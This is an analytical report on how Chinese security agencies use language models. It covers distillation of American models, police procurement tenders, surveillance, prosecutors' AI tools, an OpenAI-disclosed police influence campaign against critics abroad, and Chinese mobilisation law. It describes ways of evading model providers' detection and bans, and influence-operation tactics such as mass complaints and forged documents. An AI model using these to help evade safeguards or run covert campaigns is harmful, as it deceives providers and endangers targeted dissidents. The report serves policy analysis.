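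### Why closed weights do not close this route

Others can distill a company's model even if its weights are secret, because distillation requires only the answers the company sends to its customers. Starting from an open-weight model makes copying much cheaper, because that model can already read and write and needs training only in the new skill.

The developer of a hosted model can watch for copying and close accounts, but customers can avoid detection. In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary busy user might have.

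According to a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026, six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, took billions of tokens from American models. They spread their requests over several cloud providers and used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around bans on users in China. If one path closed, their software switched to another.

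The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Cheung, who also wants it stopped, writes that its role is important but not decisive. He cites researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its maker. Such answers suggest distillation, but a model can also pick them up from the many chatbot transcripts on the public internet.

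If the agencies are right, Chinese companies distil American models and publish the resulting weights, which the army downloads instead of having to distil the models itself. Just Security, an American law and policy site, treats this path through military-civil fusion as the main national security reason for Washington to act. A possible example in CNAS (2026) is Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese company on a DeepSeek-powered system. Any reasoning that DeepSeek had copied from an American model would have been included in the weights the unit downloaded.

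Chinese military researchers now worry about their own models being copied. In January 2026, a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University studied how an outsider could reproduce a model without access to its weights, and proposed ways to hide the reasoning revealed in its answers.

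## Police use inside China

Chinese police can download the same open-weight models as the army, but they buy their computer systems separately. A public security bureau, the local police authority, is a department of its city or county government and buys from the commercial security industry. Military-civil fusion has little to do with these purchases. The police got language models mainly through local governments' computing programmes, which began installing DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release.

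### How a police force buys AI

Local governments buy most of the surveillance equipment. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020, found that these governments bought cameras and software for programmes that Beijing had ordered. Coordination was partial, and it was unclear how well the equipment worked.

Beijing has long tried to connect these local systems. The Golden Shield Project is meant to link surveillance equipment across the country with digitised personal records, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Behind the Golden Shield*. In 2017 Meng Jianzhu, then China's security chief, briefed the party's top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order. The blogger netaskari, in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, dates the "smart policing" campaign to the same year. The campaign pushed the fragmented provincial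 bureaus to merge their databases.

A July 2026 tender from the police in Minhang, a district of Shanghai, shows how police now buy AI. The Minhang branch sought three AI agents and a platform to manage them, for at most 1.38 million yuan (just under $200,000). The tender document, Shanghai Public Security Bureau Minhang Branch's *闵行公安分局警务智能体协同支撑系统建设项目* (2026), cites an order from the city's police headquarters that every branch build agents suited to its own work. The branch advertised the contract on Shanghai's regular government procurement website, under the law for ordinary government purchases. It reserved the contract for small and medium-sized companies and did not require a defence licence.

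Some suppliers serve both the police and the PLA. iFlytek has supplied speech technology to the police, and its former subsidiary won more PLA contracts for AI than any other non-traditional vendor. A product that succeeds with one customer may therefore reach the other, but the police and the PLA have separate buyers, budgets and approvals.

The Minhang agents must run on the police intranet and get their answers from a language model on a platform inside that network. They can use whichever model the platform offers. The branch doesn't name DeepSeek, Qwen or any other base model in its requirements, so a search for model names would miss this purchase, as it misses many army purchases.

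### From city hall to the police station

Shenzhen finished installing the full version of R1 on its municipal government cloud on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the model's release, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Longgang, one of the city's districts, had put R1 on its own official network and made it available to every department, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work*.

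Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, did the same that month. Its data bureau ran R1 entirely inside the government's network, so staff did not have to upload anything to the internet. They could use it to chat, filter search results and correct errors in documents, according to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025).

A Chinese technology think tank cited in Thome (2025), *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, counted 72 provincial and city governments that had installed DeepSeek's models by early March. Most of the uses described were mundane. Guiyang had a chatbot, a complaints hotline and a system for dispatching emergency services, and Beijing had an assistant for people registering a business. Thome found no evidence at that point that the state was using DeepSeek for surveillance or repression, but thought it highly likely that the state would do so.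 Many places lacked the computing power to adopt the models quickly.

National rules followed on 10 October 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines list thirteen suitable uses. One is helping law enforcement staff record case data, find leads, write reports, look up laws and precedents, and decide how to handle a case. Another is analysing footage from drones and cameras, mainly to inspect roads, bridges and pipes, but also to spot "anomalous behavior".

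The guidelines do not recommend any particular model. For common tasks such as drafting, departments should use only products registered with the regulator. For specialised work such as law enforcement, they may train a model on their own data. The guidelines encourage provinces to run models centrally, and counties should in principle use the models provided by the government above them instead of building their own. Shanghai's police have a similar arrangement, in which branches build agents on top of a shared model service.

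The guidelines repeat a long-standing Chinese government rule that classified information must stay offline. Departments must install "guardrails" to keep state secrets, work secrets and other sensitive information out of unclassified models. They must also guard against leaks by aggregation, where a model reveals a secret by combining harmless records. Classified systems may adopt models only "steadily" and under the secrecy authority's requirements. The guidelines mention personal information, but in far less detail than official secrets.

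These rules make public chatbots a poor choice for detectives working with case files and favour local deployment. Open-weight models make local deployment cheap, though a company can also install a closed model on a customer's machines.

### Drafting, linking files and answering officers

The most detailed public description of what a police force wants from a language model is the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *上海市公安局执法办案管理系统（2026年升级改造）*, a specification for upgrading the city's case-handling system in 2026. The system should serve almost 50,000 users at once. One component is a "legal large language model", whose description does not name a base model.

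This model would summarise cases, suggest relevant articles of law and draft the documents that police need for coercive measures such as detention. For minor offences that the police can punish themselves, it would find similar cases and recommend a penalty.

It would also link case files. One agent would extract people and events from the file, arrange them on a timeline and draw a diagram of who is connected to whom. Another would compare statements, flag contradictions about times, places and actions, and suggest how to resolve them.

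Chinese police could link records long before they had language models. Reuters examined 50 government procurement documents for software that builds and automatically updates a file on each person, and found winning bids for more than half. This software works best with structured records such as identity numbers, hotel bookings and licence plates. A language model can also process free text, and may identify the "Old Wang" in one statement as the shopkeeper in another.

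Officers would be able to query the Shanghai system from their phones or desktop computers. Minhang's planned assistant is more limited and would answer questions about notices and software on the branch's intranet. Cheung and Lau write that police are piloting DeepSeek to support officers on the ground, but they cite only a law journal article and do not name a police force.

Shanghai's and Minhang's documents are requests, the second rung on the ladder of evidence. Minhang opened its bids on 7 August 2026 and allowed eight months for the work after signing, so on that schedule the system would be finished in April 2027 at the earliest. Shanghai allowed twelve months.

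Most of the cost is for things other than the model. For the case-handling upgrade, the Shanghai Public Security Bureau required the contractor to provide at least 26 development engineers and all the finished source code. In the same month as the Minhang tender, the bureau offered up to 3.5 million yuan for a year's work turning data already on the police network into clean datasets (Shanghai Public Security Bureau, *综合数据开发服务项目*, 2026). That is two and a half times Minhang's budget for its platform and all three agents.

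### Describing what the cameras see

Most automated surveillance in China does not depend on language models. Face-recognition software converts a face image into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. Other programs read licence plates or detect people and vehicles. China has used such systems since the mid-2010s, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation, *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

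Face recognition also remains central to new projects. On 16 November 2026 the Hong Kong police switched it on across their SmartView camera network. They told Zhao (*Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, 2026) that officers would review anything the system flagged and keep personal data for no more than six months.

A model that handles both images and text can describe a scene in words, so officers could search for "a man unrolling a banner" without knowing who he is, or ask for an alert whenever a crowd forms outside a government office. The old network was built to identify particular people, so this extends what the police can look for.

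The Financial Times found that local governments across China were installing new AI surveillance systems as Beijing pushed the police towards predictive policing. Its report, *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), draws on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. The interviews make the evidence stronger than procurement documents alone would, but the sample is too small to show how much of the country has changed.

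Cheung and Lau write that police are using DeepSeek's "multimodal capabilities" to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 process only text, so they probably could not do this unless a separate vision model first described the footage in words. Alibaba's Qwen family includes open-weight models that process images and video directly, which would suit this work better.

Using a model to describe all camera footage would take a lot of computing power. If it wrote 50 tokens about one frame per second from each of 1,000 cameras, it would have to process 1,000 images and produce 50,000 tokens every second. That would require several servers, and a large Chinese city has far more than 1,000 cameras. It would make more sense for a police force to use lightweight detection software to pick out the few frames worth describing.

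Minhang's second agent follows that division of labour. It is meant to catch *huangniu*, touts who resell things like tickets and appointments. The branch already has an algorithm called Huiyan ("sharp eyes") that looks for touts in surveillance video. Huiyan would continue to analyse the video, while the new agent would combine Huiyan's findings with a database of known touts, assign each suspect a warning level, alert officers and write a report on where and when the person operates.

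### Predicting crime and unrest

Police planners want to act before trouble starts. Local authorities are combining data from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media and social services, and feeding it into AI models to predict it, according to China Media Project's *Chinese surveillance gets the AI treatment* (2026).

Most of the technical work that names a police force is research. *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用* (Zhang and Cai, 2026), by an engineer at Huawei and an official of the Guangdong provincial police, proposes an early-warning system that combines database records with free text. The system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to learn how one event leads to another, and it is also trained to distinguish cases with slightly different levels of risk. It is a published design, the stage furthest from actual use.

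Evidence of contracts for related systems does not show that the systems contain a language model. A county in south-western China awarded a $200,000 contract for a platform to analyse people's "frequented areas, activity patterns and locations", according to The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025). A contract also may not result in a working system. Henan province gave the technology company Neusoft a contract for a surveillance system in September 2021, with two months to finish it. That November, Reuters (2021) could not establish whether the system was operating.

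At a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, companies showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). A sales demonstration is weaker evidence than a tender, because it does not show that any police force wants the product.

### What the Australian study found

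The broadest study of language models in Chinese law enforcement comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank founded by the Australian government. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese language models on 200 images likely to trigger censorship. They also read procurement documents, company filings, state media and more than 100 job advertisements for online censors. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research.

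The image tests showed that Chinese models censor sensitive pictures as well as text, at several layers of the system. On the wider internet, AI now does much of the censoring and can delete banned posts within seconds. Companies still hire people to judge satire, coded language and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan.

The study is most informative about what happens after an arrest. Prosecutors and prisons have named the model they use more openly than the police have:

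| Institution | Model | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai prosecutors | DeepSeek, added in March 2025 to two earlier models | Reviewing evidence, recommending sentences |
| Guizhou prosecutors | DeepSeek, from 2025 | Casework |
| Fujian prison administration | DeepSeek, reported in March 2025 | Profiles of prisoners, predictions, "control strategies" |
| A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan | DeepSeek | Psychological profiles, warnings of "abnormal emotional fluctuations" |

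Fujian's prison administration made its statement in the same month that Thome reported no evidence of repressive use. These accounts come from the institutions themselves and may be exaggerated, but they are stronger evidence than a tender because they describe systems in use or under construction.

Closed and older systems matter at least as much as open-weight ones. By October 2024, before R1 existed, iFlytek had installed its Spark language model in 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts. It also built Shanghai's "206 System". Since 2019 the system has combined data from police, prosecutors and courts and helped officials decide whom to arrest. Two academics with inside access found that it drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

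Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI in the Chinese justice system increases existing threats more than it creates new ones. That fits their evidence, because almost every function they describe existed in some form before language models.

### Official success stories and working systems

According to an article on Shenzhen Government Online, digital assistants format documents with 95% accuracy, cut review time by 90% and have an error rate below 5%. The accuracy and error figures may be the same result stated twice, and correct formatting does not make the contents true. In Anhui, an iFlytek system reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing certain cases by 50% to 70%, according to Ryan and colleagues, but this is an improvement only if prosecutors still notice when the evidence is weak.

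Police academics have also promoted the technology. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025) presents DeepSeek as a remedy for slow responses and inefficient service.

Cheung and Lau were much less impressed, judging in October 2025 that most police applications were still pilots, that police stations relied heavily on manpower, and that officers used DeepSeek mostly to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Their only citation for the last two points is Minxin Pei's 2024 book *The Sentinel State*. It may well support the point about manpower, but it cannot support the one about DeepSeek, which became popular in 2025.

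The judgement is plausible anyway. Ordos's staff were using R1 for simple office tasks, drafting is one of the easiest uses to set up, and much of what Shanghai wanted in 2026 was still help with paperwork. The judgement may be out of date for video, where the Financial Times found a wave of new installations. The two findings are compatible, since a bureau might use a text model mainly for reports while it replaces its cameras.

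More AI will not necessarily make the police more unified. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report by Mei with Jake Rinaldi (2026), describes the technology as a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy that Xi has not restructured. According to the report, AI platforms are meant to give the central government a better view of what local forces are doing, but they may create new vulnerabilities.

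### Risks to the people policed

Prediction produces many false alarms when the predicted event is rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are planning a banned protest. A system that identifies 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 people who are not planning one, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be correct.

Chinese police face little outside scrutiny, whereas a force that had to justify each visit in court might find such a system useless. A visit to an innocent person may still serve the Chinese police's purpose, because people behave cautiously if they believe someone is watching. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told The New York Times that the system "doesn't need to achieve a very high accuracy" to have the desired effect.

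Mistakes are hard to correct later. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024. China prosecutes more than a million people a year, so the conviction rate must be above 99.9%, higher than the 99.7% given by Ryan and colleagues. The academics who studied the 206 System found that prosecutors told defendants its final recommendation but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy.

The national guidelines confine AI to a "supportive" role, which should leave the decision to a person. In Shanghai, however, a prosecutor who wants to depart from the model's recommendation, whether by dropping a case or by choosing probation over prison, must explain why and complete an approval form for a senior official. Agreeing with the model takes less work, so over time prosecutors may come to follow its recommendations by default.

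Minorities face greater risks. Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to select people for investigation and arrest. Ryan and colleagues write that early versions of the system wrongly labelled some people "high risk" and that police had orders to follow it without question. A newer model trained on the resulting case files could learn to treat being Uyghur as a sign of danger in itself.

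Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most of its commercial rivals cannot currently analyse Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean well enough for surveillance, because the markets are too small to repay the cost of development. The state is therefore funding its own models to monitor speech, text and video in those languages. Open-weight models contribute less in this area than in others, though they may serve as a starting point for further training.

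Demand for such monitoring may grow. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply the labour needed to enforce a law that applies in homes and classrooms. This is a prediction, and they do not present it as evidence that such a system already exists.

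Chinese authors raise some of the same problems. Cheung and Lau found concerns about data security, algorithmic bias and transparency in the Chinese literature. A Chinese legal scholar cited by Ryan and colleagues warns that vendors may treat court algorithms as trade secrets, which would keep anyone from examining them. The national guidelines warn of invented answers and of "digital formalism", where officials install or use technology for show.

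Shanghai's police also want software to monitor their own officers. The 2026 specification includes alerts for officers who freeze a company's assets for profit, impose a fine when the law requires prosecution, or leave a lawyer's request unanswered. Many of the "models" in that part of the document are fixed rules, such as one that blocks an officer from issuing five penalties within a minute. These checks could protect suspects from some abuses, but the alerts go to the police's own supervisors.

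## A police operation against critics abroad

Chinese police also pursue critics who live abroad. The main evidence that they use open-weight models for this comes from one ChatGPT user, who repeatedly pasted in internal status reports and asked it to improve the wording. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the account, which OpenAI had banned and linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user called the work "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against the Communist Party's opponents in China and abroad. OpenAI did not name the user or the police force.

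### The plan that ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia.

The user already had a six-part plan. Operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi and attack her stance on immigration, partly by emailing complaints to Japanese politicians in the names of invented foreign residents. They would stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and use American tariffs to draw attention away from China. They would also post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

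ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead. It covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

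OpenAI found a small number of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October. They included memes that tied Takaichi to the far right or complained about tariffs. In November, other accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. The phrase is rare enough that finding it in these posts is good evidence that the campaign was real.

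Almost nobody saw the campaign. By 28 November, no video on its apparent YouTube channel had more than four views. Most of the posts on X and Pixiv drew no response, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, because the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

### Hundreds of staff and more than 100 tactics

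The user's other status reports described a much larger effort. One gave a figure of 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. According to the reports, the operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). That judgement depends heavily on the user's own figures, and someone reporting to superiors has a reason to exaggerate a team's work.

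The status reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. Operators claimed to have provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of another dissident, Jie Lijian. Some said they had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America, and had forged papers from a US county court to get a platform to remove content. Inside China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if strangers had made them.

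OpenAI matched some of this to public evidence. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and searches for him returned impostors. Five Bluesky accounts imitating him were all created on the same day in December 2024. Voice of America reported on the fake obituaries in 2023. The user also described a website that published dissidents' personal details, which OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network. In 2023, Meta attributed that network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI could not confirm the false complaints, the forged papers or the impersonation of American officials.

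In one update, the user wrote that a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments. But harassment does not need a large audience, because a threatening message only has to reach its target. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up.

### Which models the police named

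The user described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content writing and internal paperwork. OpenAI concluded that this work relied mainly on locally deployed open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The most specific evidence is a monthly report in which the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm the claim and did not match the models to particular tasks.

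R1 and Qwen2.5 could translate posts, summarise a target's opinions and draft comments. YOLOv8, from the Western company Ultralytics, finds and labels objects in images, so it could help sort photographs but cannot write anything.

None of the three models can generate images. A Pixiv account that used the campaign's hashtag had four cartoons listed as AI-generated, but OpenAI found no sign that its own models had made them. If that account belonged to the operation, the operators used at least one more model, which could have been hosted or open-weight.

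The evidence for the campaign is stronger than the evidence for what open-weight models did in it. OpenAI matched a real operation to public posts, but the user's only claim about R1 and Qwen2.5 was that teams had tried them. That claim is plausible because OpenAI had earlier caught users in China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

### Refusals, records and bans

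The case shows that a developer can act against misuse when it runs the model itself, an ability it gives up over downloaded copies when it publishes the weights. A downloaded copy may still refuse some requests, because developers train models to do so.

| | ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers | R1 or Qwen2.5 on police servers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user could rephrase a request but not change the model | The police can rephrase, or retrain the model to comply |
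| Record | OpenAI could examine the user's requests | Only the police have a record, if they keep one |
| Ban | OpenAI closed the account | The developer cannot withdraw the files |

OpenAI's record of the user's requests proved more useful than ChatGPT's refusal to plan the Takaichi campaign, which the operators ran anyway. ChatGPT did edit status reports about the wider operations, and the account still worked about two weeks after the refusal. Because the user kept returning, OpenAI learned the hashtag, found the posts and exposed the operation. If the user had edited the reports with a local copy of Qwen2.5, OpenAI would have had no requests to examine.

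It is unclear why this user used ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, when colleagues had local models. The local models may have written worse prose or been available only on an office network.

Hosted models also produce propaganda before anyone notices. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts that probably came from China and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. One group seems to have worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. The other used terms typical of China's public security system.

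ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li". When users asked for a system to monitor online opinion, it gave general advice on storing data but not on collecting it. It also wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and drew cartoons criticising American tariffs, which fake accounts posted on X. OpenAI eventually banned both groups of users. Most of their posts drew little or no response.

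### Did open weights make the difference?

It is unclear whether the police turned to an open-weight model after ChatGPT refused. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* says the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign, but OpenAI concluded only that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user came to ChatGPT with a six-part plan, and the operators carried out something very close to it, so they may not have needed a model to finish the planning.

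Many of the tactics are also older than the models. The fake obituaries date from August 2023. That year, American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign that included fake accounts and hacked livestreams. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

Keeping accounts open and getting people to read the posts was probably harder than writing enough of them. If 300 people wrote 50,000 posts, each would have to write about 167. At 100 tokens each, the posts would total five million tokens, which a server producing 2,000 tokens a second could write in about 42 minutes.

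In the same publication, OpenAI describes a Russian operation which suggests that a post's text may have little effect on how many people see it. A user in the operation had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

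Open-weight models could help most with foreign languages. *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund study (Ohlberg 2026), says that Chinese companies running campaigns abroad are short of skilled staff who know the languages, and that generative AI may ease the shortage. The Takaichi campaign shows limited benefit so far, since even its main hashtag seems to have needed correcting.

The police could also have got that help from a Chinese developer's hosted model, or paid a company to install a closed model on their own machines. Either would have kept their requests from OpenAI. Open weights offered a cheaper way to do this and also kept the requests from the Chinese developer, though a police force may value that less when the developer is subject to the same government.

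OpenAI has an interest in how people interpret the case. It competes with DeepSeek and Alibaba, mainly by selling access to closed models, though it has published some open-weight ones. It also presents its work as a way to build "democratic AI". In June OpenAI wrote that China's strategy of cyber special operations "emphasizes" locally deployed Chinese open-weight models. That is a firm conclusion to draw from one user's descriptions, and OpenAI could not confirm even the trials. But OpenAI also disclosed unflattering facts, including that its own model had edited the operation's paperwork.

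### What the GoLaxy documents show

Some accounts present GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, as another case of covert propaganda built on DeepSeek. *The GoLaxy Documents*, a Vanderbilt University archive published by Goldstein and Benson in 2025, contains leaked files from the company. The files describe GoPro, a system for tracking political opinion, choosing targets and sending them messages through fake accounts. GoLaxy staff claimed that China's main spy agency had used parts of it, as had a PLA intelligence bureau and front-line units of the PLA's Strategic Support Force.

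The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes DeepSeek as the model that powers GoLaxy's fake personas. Brett Goldstein told Thomson, a reporter for The Register, that some of the documents refer to DeepSeek. The documents' searchable text never mentions DeepSeek, and the latest date in it is in March 2024, ten months before the release of R1. Many pages are images, which could contain a mention.

The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) cites a different source for the connection: GoLaxy's website, where the company said its public-facing platform had begun using DeepSeek. Ohlberg also found that the company credited DeepSeek with making its monitoring of public opinion more effective. She writes that systems that post without human operators still seem to be mostly in testing. The better evidence therefore links DeepSeek to monitoring rather than to the fake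 personas, and it rests on the company's own claims. GoLaxy told the newspaper that it was not building a bot network and had done no work related to elections.

The documents are better evidence of what was possible before DeepSeek. In a presentation from around 2020, the GoPro team said it had built several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Its software could already rewrite a text several ways without changing its meaning. The team had more trouble with the accounts than with the text. In a note from November 2020, operators were told to leave hours between likes and follows, partly because the team had too few internet addresses.

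## What open release adds to what the state could get anyway

If DeepSeek had never published R1's weights, Chinese police bureaus could still have bought language models from someone. Open release adds only what users could not have obtained without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging each risk against what people can already do with existing tools, including closed models, and against the defences already in place. They found too little research to show how much risk open models add. The same evidence is missing for the Chinese cases, because the records show what a unit wanted or built but not what it would have done without open models.

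### The cases side by side

| User | Base model | Supplier | Purpose | Strongest evidence | Possible without open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT team (army academy and universities) | LLaMA-13B | Built in-house | Military question-answering | Paper on a prototype | Yes, with a licensed Chinese model |
| Army unit in Anhui | DeepSeek "and other large models" | Unknown | Cyber training range | Procurement notice | Yes |
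| Army programmers on a closed network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Unknown | Writing software, building agents | Request for comments | Yes, after up to four negotiations |
| PLA customers of 100 Trust | DeepSeek | 100 Trust | AI servers | Contracts won | Yes, but perhaps from a larger supplier |
| Norinco | DeepSeek | Norinco | P60 combat-support vehicle | Public unveiling | Yes, and the model's role is unclear |
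| PLA Unit 96941 | Unnamed small model, trained on GPT-3.5 outputs | Built in-house | Summarising code | Published paper | Yes, by training a small model from scratch |
| Shanghai police | Not named | Unknown | Case files and drafting | Tender | Yes |
| Fujian prisons | DeepSeek | Unknown | Profiles of prisoners | The prison administration's own statement | Yes |
| Police targeting critics abroad | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, in trials | Unknown | Covert campaigns | One user's reports, partly matched to public posts | Yes, and many tactics predate the models |

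The estimates in the last column assume that Chinese developers would have built equally good models without publishing them, and that the state could have obtained copies.

### Five premises

The argument for restricting release because of these users has five premises:

1. Chinese security agencies use open-weight models.
2. They would be less capable if the weights were not public.
3. The difference is large enough to matter.
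4. A rule could prevent it.
5. The rule would be worth its cost.

The argument needs all five, so strong evidence for the first cannot make up for weak evidence for the second. The documented cases support the first, though more strongly for trials and office work than for operations.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), one of the strongest published cases for restriction, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of releasing some future models may outweigh the benefits, partly because users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot take the files back. Both points apply to the Chinese army and police. But the argument is strongest for users who could not otherwise get a comparable model, such as a criminal gang, and China has more than a dozen organisations that build powerful models.

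### What Chinese law lets the state demand

The best-known provision is Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" (English version, *2017 PRC National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 16 lets their officers, with approval, question people and read or take relevant files. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* quotes both articles.

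Specialists disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law can compel people to do. Murray Scot Tanner, who studies China's security services, wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that the law defines intelligence broadly enough to cover almost any political, economic or technological issue. His article, reprinted as *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, adds that the law punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work without saying whether refusing to help counts. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to help with intelligence work.

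On a narrower reading, "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 means that companies owe only the help that other laws specify. Huawei made a similar argument when Western governments began to exclude its equipment. A Chinese developer would struggle to find an independent court to confirm this reading.

Even on the broad reading, the law covers only intelligence work. It gives powers to the state security agencies and the intelligence branches of the police and army. An army cyber unit might use the law to demand a model from Zhipu, but a military hospital that wanted help with medical records could not.

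The National Defense Law applies more widely and is vaguer. Under Article 7, enterprises must support and take part in national defence, according to China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*. Article 51 lets the state take over equipment, facilities, premises and "other properties" for defence mobilisation, with compensation for direct losses, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020).

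The most specific rules are in the National Defense Mobilization Law. Its revised version has 82 articles and took effect on 1 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The Chinese text is in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), on a Communist Party website. Three of its articles matter most for AI developers:

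- Article 47 tells organisations with assigned military research or production tasks to stockpile what they need, including technology, data and software. This duty applies in peacetime.
- Article 49 applies after the state declares mobilisation. Companies that supply technology, data or software for those tasks must then put military needs first.
- Article 14 lets the cabinet and the Central Military Commission act at once against a "direct threat" and report to the legislature at the same time.

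The threat can be to China's "development interests" as well as its territory. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* expects the revision to broaden the state's power to requisition property. According to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, the institute also thinks Beijing could invoke the law without being at war.

Samantha Hoffman makes the strongest claim in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, writing that the legal system treats a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a "mobilizable asset". This fairly describes what the state could do in a war, but the draft law is less clear about model weights than about machines. The April 2026 draft defined the civilian resources open to requisition as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which plainly covers a data centre but might not cover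 a copy of a file. The draft would also have let governments fine companies that refused or deliberately delayed military procurement, though it was unclear whether this applied before mobilisation.

In peacetime, the law relies more on persuasion. Article 48 tells the state to use market mechanisms and to encourage companies to help build up military research and production capacity. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw think tank, argues that the revision is not revolutionary but greatly increases the state's ability to mobilise technological and digital resources quickly.

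### Whether the state gets what the law allows

China's mobilisation system has often worked badly. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that it suffered from a confusing bureaucracy, poor staffing and unreliable data about available resources. The problem seems to persist. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimate that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, Domino Theory reports, although China controls roughly 70% of the world's drone production capacity. A Beijing defence think tank blamed the shortfall on the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms.

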